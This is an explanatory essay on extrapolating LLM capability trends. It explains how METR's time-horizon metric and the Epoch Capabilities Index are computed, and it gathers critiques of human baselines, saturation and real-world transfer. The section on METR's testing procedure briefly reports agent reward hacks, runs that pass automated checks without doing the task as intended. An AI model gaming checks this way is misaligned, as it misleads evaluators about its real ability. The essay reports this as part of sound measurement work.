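# Whether the growth of LLM capabilities can be extrapolated, and what better benchmarks would have to measure

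## The argument from past progress and the terms it uses

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that take in and produce text. Developers train them on enormous collections of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training teaches them to follow instructions, write code and work through problems in steps. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates the field's progress by comparing OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely get through a coherent paragraph in 2019, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote complex programs in one go six years later.

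Researchers measure this progress with tests, plot the results against the models' release dates and fit a curve to the points. Many forecasters then extend the curve past the last point, which is called extrapolation. Whether this is justified matters because such forecasts already shape policy and people's choices of education and career, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. A *New York Times* article reprinted by The Indian Express describes investors studying one such chart for signs that the AI boom is tapering off.

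### What a test of a model consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. One example task comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The model receives data files in one format and a few examples of the same data in another. It has to work out the conversion rules and write a program that applies them. Software then checks the result and records success or failure. A model's score on a benchmark is usually the percentage of tasks it solved.

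A language model alone can only return text, so for a task like this one the testers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it open files, run its program, read the error message and try again, for minutes or hours without human help. This software is called the harness (Kwa and colleagues call it a scaffold), and it supplies the tools, memory and budget. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, so two teams can publish different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

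People also attempt the tasks, and researchers calibrate the benchmark against their times or scores, which form the human baseline. The baseline for the data-conversion task is 56 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at such figures. Typically, about four software engineers attempt a task with the same instructions and automatic scorer as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead, so the human baselines also depend partly on judgment.

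### Four premises

Kwa and colleagues made the best-known extrapolation from data of this kind. They predicted that, if their results generalize to real software work, AI systems will within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Many readers left out the condition. The full argument from a trend in test results to a claim about what AI will be able to do has four premises.

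1. **The scale measures a general capability.** Evidence on this comes from studies of the tests themselves, which examine whether a higher score reflects broader ability or only more skill at one family of tasks.
2. **The fitted curve has the right shape.** Here the evidence consists of comparisons between rival curves on the same data, together with the record of earlier forecasts.
3. **The causes of past growth will persist.** Figures on the computing power, money, data and research effort that go into new models bear on this.
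4. **Performance on tests carries over to work.** The relevant evidence comes from trials and company records in which people measured AI on jobs that somebody needed done.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true. A forecast of next year's result on the same benchmark depends only on the claims about the curve and its causes, not on those about general ability or office work. A forecast that AI will replace software engineers depends on all four. Much confusion comes from evidence for the more modest forecast being used to support the more ambitious one.

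Two of the problems concern what psychologists call construct validity and criterion validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as success at work. A written exam for learner drivers may measure knowledge of the rules of the road very well but still poorly predict who will crash.

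Both problems occur with language models. According to Second Thoughts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a person 50 minutes, yet failed almost completely at visual puzzles that people often solve in a few minutes. That should not happen if "50 minutes" describes a general capability, so the doubt concerns construct validity. An earlier case shows a failure of criterion validity. By 2018, according to the same essay, language models had passed human performance on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most practical purposes.

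The newest models still do better on some kinds of task than on others. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of the press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. One of those tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

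### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it needs to double is its doubling time. If a quantity starts at $h_0$ and has doubling time $D$, then after time $t$ it stands at

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Lee (2026) makes this point about METR's chart in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), doubling every 7 months means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while doubling every 3.5 months means a factor of about 10.

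METR's chart tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from 40 hours, how long would it take for a model to be able to do a task of 2,000 hours, a working year?

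Going from 40 to 2,000 is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months from November 2026, until the summer of 2028. At 7 months per doubling, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, it would take about 40 months, until the spring of 2030.

An error in the starting point shifts the forecast relatively little. If the true figure today were 20 hours instead of 40, the forecast would slip by one doubling. A tenfold overestimate would delay it by 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their trend would still matter if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. But the delay stays this small only if growth remains exponential, and no measured model comes near 2,000 hours, so all 5.6 doublings are extrapolated.

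The main rival to the exponential is the sigmoid, or logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. It first grows almost exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling. With ceiling $L$, growth rate $k$ and midpoint $t_0$, its formula is

$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Long before $t_0$, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1, so growth is approximately exponential. At $t_0$, the inflection point, growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The curve is then at half its ceiling, so only one more doubling is left.

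Forecasters can easily miss a sigmoid's bend because it shows late. When a sigmoid with ceiling $L$ has reached the value $h$, its percentage growth rate is $k(1 - h/L)$, so a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its original rate. Suppose time horizons were going to level off at 400 hours and so never reach 2,000. At 40 hours, the curve would look nearly the same as one that never levels off, and measurements this noisy could easily hide the difference. Ge and colleagues hold that data alone cannot in general rule out either shape, which is why the causes behind the trend matter as much as the fit.

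### Why percentages run out

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at these puzzles, and in May 2025 the score on the benchmark stood at 3.0%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0%. OpenAI ran that test itself, but an error of a few points would not change the conclusion that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the maximum for the test to be useful in telling them apart. The difference between a model at 95% and one at 97% may be due to luck or a couple of faulty puzzles.

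Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose prose was drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, while human experts score roughly 90%.

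A score with a maximum cannot show long-run exponential growth. A score that starts at 3% has room for only five doublings (6, 12, 24, 48, 96), and scores on ARC-AGI-2 have already gone through them. After that, the score must level off even if the underlying ability keeps doubling. The steep part of the rise is no more reliable, because if most tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, a modest improvement takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. Scores on any bounded test will therefore follow a rough S-curve, whose shape depends partly on how the designers mixed easy and hard tasks.

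A forecaster also cannot join the scores from one benchmark to those from the next, because 40% on an old test and 40% on its harder successor represent different levels of ability. Second Thoughts adds that nobody can forecast how the models of 2035 will score on tests hard enough to challenge them, since those tests do not exist yet. One alternative is METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work and so has no upper limit. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

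### Who relies on the trend, and who doubts it

Sarma and colleagues call people "scaling maximalists" if they expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. AGI here means systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues count Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the maximalists, and regard the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues as the most detailed public statement of the view.

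Others extend measured curves directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) projects a combined capability score out to October 2028. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though it leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls METR's time horizon his favourite single benchmark and reports that many expect it to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over weeks should be able to do so over months.

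In November 2026, a METR investigation of Anthropic gave new support to the argument from past progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no evidence of a major slowdown over the next 12 months but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* makes a "naive extrapolation" from METR's findings that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, may be less than a year away. It also acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

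Critics of the extrapolation dispute different premises. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential rise in METR's data but question the scale. They estimate that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus raises a complaint about the 50% threshold: a system that fails half the time is valuable when a person checks its output but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer. Ge and colleagues argue that the data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Yann LeCun, whom Sarma and colleagues cite as a leading advocate of a paradigm change, expects the present approach to stop yielding progress because he thinks language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan.

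Perhaps the most common doubt is whether test results predict how well AI does at actual work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) compares Amodei's expectation that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027 with findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and concludes that the trends overstate the length of the tasks AI can handle there by a factor of more than 30. Sayash Kapoor, co-author with Arvind Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks.

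METR's own staff belong to neither camp. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, a METR researcher, has said people are "reading too much into the graph". Her colleagues also disagree about where the trend leads. When the *New York Times* reporter asked METR's researchers how likely runaway self-improvement was to begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

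## Measuring models by the length of tasks they complete

The graph Von Arx warned people about comes from a fairly short calculation that turns each model's successes and failures into a single time horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but still failed to string the steps together. If that is right, agents should fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's data, the models of early 2025 completed nearly all of the tasks that take people the least time, and their success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

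### From task results to a time horizon

METR combined three benchmarks because no single one had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Second Thoughts explains. The easiest, SWAA, has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress given eight hours. HCAST supplies most of the tasks in between, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first version of the combined suite had 170 tasks. Because every task has a length in human time, a ten-second question and an eight-hour project can go on the same scale.

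METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the staff test a new model. They first try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run it six times on each task in a larger, separate set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Software and human reviewers check the results for reward hacks, which are runs that passed without doing the task as intended, and the reviewers decide how to score each one. If a model cheats often, its final time horizon can depend heavily on whether they count these runs as successes or failures, or discard them.

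The next step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the previous section, but here it describes how success falls with task length and has nothing to do with growth over the years:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of solving it, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, which is why $h$ is the 50% horizon. Fitting finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's results on all the tasks. The logarithms build in the assumption that lengthening a task from 5 to 10 minutes makes it harder by the same amount as lengthening it from 5 to 10 hours.

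Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method is a form of item-response theory, which test designers use to place people and exam questions on one scale. Test designers usually estimate each question's difficulty from people's answers, whereas METR sets a task's difficulty in advance from the time humans take to complete it. This makes the horizon easy to understand, since it is measured in minutes and hours, but any error in the human times causes an error in the horizon.

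The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80%, the expression inside $\sigma$ has to equal the natural logarithm of 4 (about 1.39), because 80% means four successes for every failure. Solving for the task length gives

$$h_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if $\beta$ is 1, but about 1.2 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in the length of task they complete four times out of five.

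Real models can have quite flat curves. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 and a half hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.53. Toby Ord asked in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) whether agents fail the way radioactive atoms decay, with the same small chance in every minute of a task. If they did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly 5 hours for Opus 4.6. The actual figure is about a fifth of that, so the curve is flatter than a constant failure rate would produce, and factors other than length strongly affected which tasks the model could do.

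METR's results for GPT-5 support the same conclusion. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first version of the suite. According to METR, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs would have given the same result every time on only about 1 task in 32. So a 50% horizon largely reflects which tasks a model can do, and rerunning the model on a task it has failed will often not help.

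The hours on the chart measure how long the tasks take people. An agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind long tasks that are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

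METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### The published values

Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks of around 110 minutes, and thought that task length might have been doubling faster than every seven months since 2024. METR estimates that GPT-2 managed tasks of about 2 seconds. Lee gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024.

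In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy for an agent to cheat on. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Some of the new estimates are given below in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

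| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

None of these models had changed. GPT-5's score rose by more than half a doubling mainly because METR had changed the tasks and because results vary from run to run. Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect made less difference. On the old tasks, o3 scored 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, but on the new ones it scored 116 and 119.

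Since older models lost ground and newer ones gained, the trend became steeper too. The doubling times in days were:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The measured growth rate depends heavily on the start date. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, every 131 days by about 7, and every 89 days by about 17. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better overall, but says the revision showed how important it is to define which population of tasks the suite should represent.

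METR's estimates are least certain for the newest models, because METR can only find where a model's success rate falls to one half if the model fails enough tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and according to Lee its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign of acceleration. Lee thinks nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

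METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was the 14 and a half hours mentioned above. The 12-hour estimate includes a correction made on 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that keeps the parameters from taking extreme values when data are scarce. The penalty matters most for a model that passes nearly every task, because there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve falls. A slightly flatter curve can then fit about as well and reach 50% at a much longer task length. Later that month, METR's *Notes* listed a study by Alexander Barry of how much other modelling choices change the estimates.

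On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Marcus gives the model's value as 16 hours, which is best read as a lower bound. He reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried the model had "broken" the graph. In the same period METR had no published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

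### How good the human times are

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, accuses METR of basing its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The sample is certainly not typical of workers in general. METR describes the people in it as skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Choosing such people is reasonable if the purpose is to measure how long an expert needs. The small size of the sample is harder to defend, because with about four people per task, one unusually fast or slow person can change the task's measured length considerably.

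In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The horizons of the newest models depend on these long tasks.

METR's main caveat is that the times are probably too long, because the people it hires have never seen the project, whereas an employee knows the code, the earlier discussions and what the manager wants. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. A regular team member might need much less time.

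ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or from an estimate. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because the successful experts' times understate the difficulty of a task that others failed. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

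The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too. On a logarithmic chart, this lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. ErnestScribbler notes that METR's public data cannot rule out that stronger people worked on the harder tasks, which would produce such an error. Suppose the recorded times are right for 2-minute tasks, but a typical expert would need 16 hours for the tasks recorded as 8 hours. The true range of task lengths is then 480-fold instead of 240-fold, so each doubling on METR's scale is worth about 1.13 real doublings, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be about 116. Progress would then be faster than the chart suggests, but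 if weaker people had done the harder tasks, it would be slower. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

Witkin's objection therefore seriously weakens claims such as "this model can do 12 hours of work", but it weakens the claim that horizons double every few months much less. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, even a forecast of when AI will reach a given task length would move by only about five months.

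### Whether length measures difficulty

Even if the timings were perfect, a task that takes people longer might not be harder for a machine. Ord notes that AI systems often fail simple problems of spatial reasoning or intuitive physics that people solve quickly, while they quickly complete other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. He still thinks such a clear trend across very different tasks suggests that METR is measuring something real.

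Nguyen and Fithian find that, within METR's own suite, the logarithm of the time humans take on a task overall tracks how hard the task is for AI, although the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A kink like this can distort the trend, because progress will appear to speed up when models reach task lengths where difficulty rises slowly and to slow down when they move past them.

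Horizons can differ greatly outside software. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, collected several examples in a note for METR (2026). Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but in tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at its screen, they are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models have poor vision. Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

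Marcus raises a related objection, that METR's graph is about software development and not general intelligence. He argues that a 16-hour horizon does not mean Mythos can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours, and he doubts that it could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR agrees that the figure does not transfer. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, but it also found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. If the rates are similar, a domain with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter is between 5 and 7 doublings behind, or roughly two to two and a half years at 131 days per doubling. So a short horizon in some domain today is weak evidence that it will stay short, as long as growth there continues.

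The method also seems not to work at all on some task sets. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, though one would expect more expensive jobs to take engineers longer and AIs to fail at them more often. Kwa writes that he still does not know why there is no correlation. Price may be a poor measure of working time, in which case the result is weak evidence about horizons. If price does track working time, the link between length and difficulty depends on how METR chose its tasks.

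The choice of tasks also lets developers game the measurement. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of a few hours that determined the leading models' horizons at the time, and that many of them were cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could raise its horizon without making it better at much else. The essay suggests that the opposite happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed all six tasks of two to four hours. Developers were cautious about cybersecurity skills in early 2025 because these skills can do harm, so Anthropic may have held the model back in this area, though this is a guess. The larger suite of January 2026 reduced the problem by more than doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31.

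### How the tasks differ from ordinary work

Witkin calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic, and METR's own researchers, Kwa and colleagues, list systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Software can score every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it requires sensible value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few punish mistakes. Each difference probably makes the tests easier than real work. Longer test tasks don't make up for this, since a long task can differ from real work in the same ways as a short one.

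METR has measured some of the effect. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. For instance, an agent may write code that passes every automatic check but that the project's owner would send back.

The way developers choose benchmark tasks creates a further problem. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. Work that looks out of reach for AI in the near future is therefore less likely to be included, and progress on the included tasks will tend to look fast. Ord notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and software rewards it when it succeeds, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. AI companies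 can therefore most easily train their models on the kind of task that METR can most easily score.

According to Lee, such tests leave out several features of real work: tasks are connected to other tasks and other people, it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Company data suggest that these conditions make models much less successful. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, long after METR's chart had passed 12 hours.

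METR says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks with a computable score. Witkin's claim that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers seems too strong. A model that cannot complete an 8-hour programming task under ideal conditions is unlikely to complete a messy one of the same length. The horizon therefore works reasonably well as an upper limit for work of this kind, though it is a poor estimate of what a model will do on the job.

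### Why the 50% threshold matters

Marcus's reliability objection to the 50% threshold also changes what it means to say that Mythos "broke" the graph. He accepts that the model solves nearly all of METR's tasks half the time, but points out that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and more at 95%.

According to the formula, a 12-hour horizon shrinks for 99% success to about 7 minutes if $\beta$ is 1 and to about 20 seconds if $\beta$ is 0.6. These figures are not measurements, because the far end of a fitted curve depends heavily on the assumed shape, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. METR gives this as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, along with the many additional short tasks it would need.

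METR's main reply is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. Its February 2026 figures roughly support this. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to 14.5 hours, doubling every 4.5 months, and the 80% horizon rose from 37 seconds to 63 minutes, doubling every 5.2 months. Comparing only two models is crude, but it suggests that reliability also improves quickly, though a little more slowly.

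If the curves keep the same steepness, requiring higher reliability only delays the trend. With $\beta$ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, or 3.3 doublings behind. At 131 days per doubling, a model would reach a given length at 80% about 14 months after an earlier model reached it at 50%. That delay should do little to reassure somebody worried about fast progress. The 80% horizon is far more relevant to somebody who wants to use a model today without checking its work, though the model would still fail about one in five tasks of that length.

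### The update of November 2026

According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, for the update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment and colleagues. These additions address the ceiling that Mythos had reached. The press report that Faisal relayed the same month gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between METR's January figures of 131 and 89 days.

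However, longer tasks make the problem of human timing worse. If about four engineers each attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for about 160 hours of skilled work to time it. Thirty such tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two working years for one person, before any model had been tested. Estimates are much cheaper, but the trend would then depend on how well experts can guess the length of work that nobody has done under test conditions. Their guesses could easily have the bias that ErnestScribbler worries about, an error that grows with the length of the task. Progress would look slower than it is if experts underestimated week-long projects more than hour-long ones, and faster if they overestimated them more.

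The open-ended tasks address the complaint that METR tests only what a computer can score. Two of them, designing new evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, require judgment that would matter if AI took over AI research. Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

The verdict that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful is hard to interpret. Newsroom America, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, also writes that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use, but Newsroom America does not explain what the bar was. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the models improved over the year than that their designs are now good enough.

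This contrast with coding is expected, given how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and dependable signal of success, which a program that runs or a proof that passes checking can provide. Choosing a new research direction gives no such signal, or gives it only months later. The lack of a clear signal also makes these skills hard to chart. METR can rate a design as above or below some bar, but that does not yield a number of hours, and a few ratings a year apart cannot show whether growth is exponential. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

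## Combining many benchmarks into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects than METR's time horizon and doesn't require timing people on tasks, because Epoch AI computes it from scores on existing benchmarks. These benchmarks test models on tasks such as school mathematics, common-sense puzzles, cybersecurity problems and guessing the country shown in a photograph. To make the scores comparable, Epoch AI estimates how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another.

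### How the index links old tests to new ones

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which three researchers at Epoch AI wrote with two at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google DeepMind also paid for the work. The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

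$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic curve that METR uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the score rises with capability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.

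Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a low slope, but only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. WeirdML can therefore rank models over a wider range of capability, while ARC-AGI separates similar models more sharply.

Models that took both an easy and a hard test link the two. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on practice papers for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, according to Epoch AI. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 73% on the old one and 12% on the new one. By the formula, the model is 1 unit above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new test's, so the new test is 3 units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test is therefore 3 units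 above the old test's difficulty. Its score on the old test would be about 95%, which we can calculate without running that test.

A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. It had about five scores for each of the 253 values it estimated. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, and nothing in it forces newer models to get higher capability estimates.

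The links are weakest for the hardest tests. If every model scores between 0% and 3% on a new test, the results show that it is hard but give little idea of how hard. *Rosetta Stone* says its estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its questions.

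### What fixes the zero and the unit

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change the predicted scores, because the gaps between them would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes wouldn't change the predicted scores either. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as people did for the Celsius scale using the freezing and boiling points of water.

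*Rosetta Stone* puts the zero of its scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, and fixes the unit by setting that test's slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For its published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, so one unit on it equals about 24 index points. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since added data and changed the fitting method.

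Ratios between scores on the index are therefore meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the published scale but 46% higher on the WinoGrande scale. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI calls absolute values meaningless by themselves and recommends looking at differences. It says a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Small differences should also be treated with caution, because new results can change the values of old models. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in an Epoch AI table that runs to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in a later one. Their ranges of plausible values overlap in both tables.

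### The trend and the forecast for October 2028

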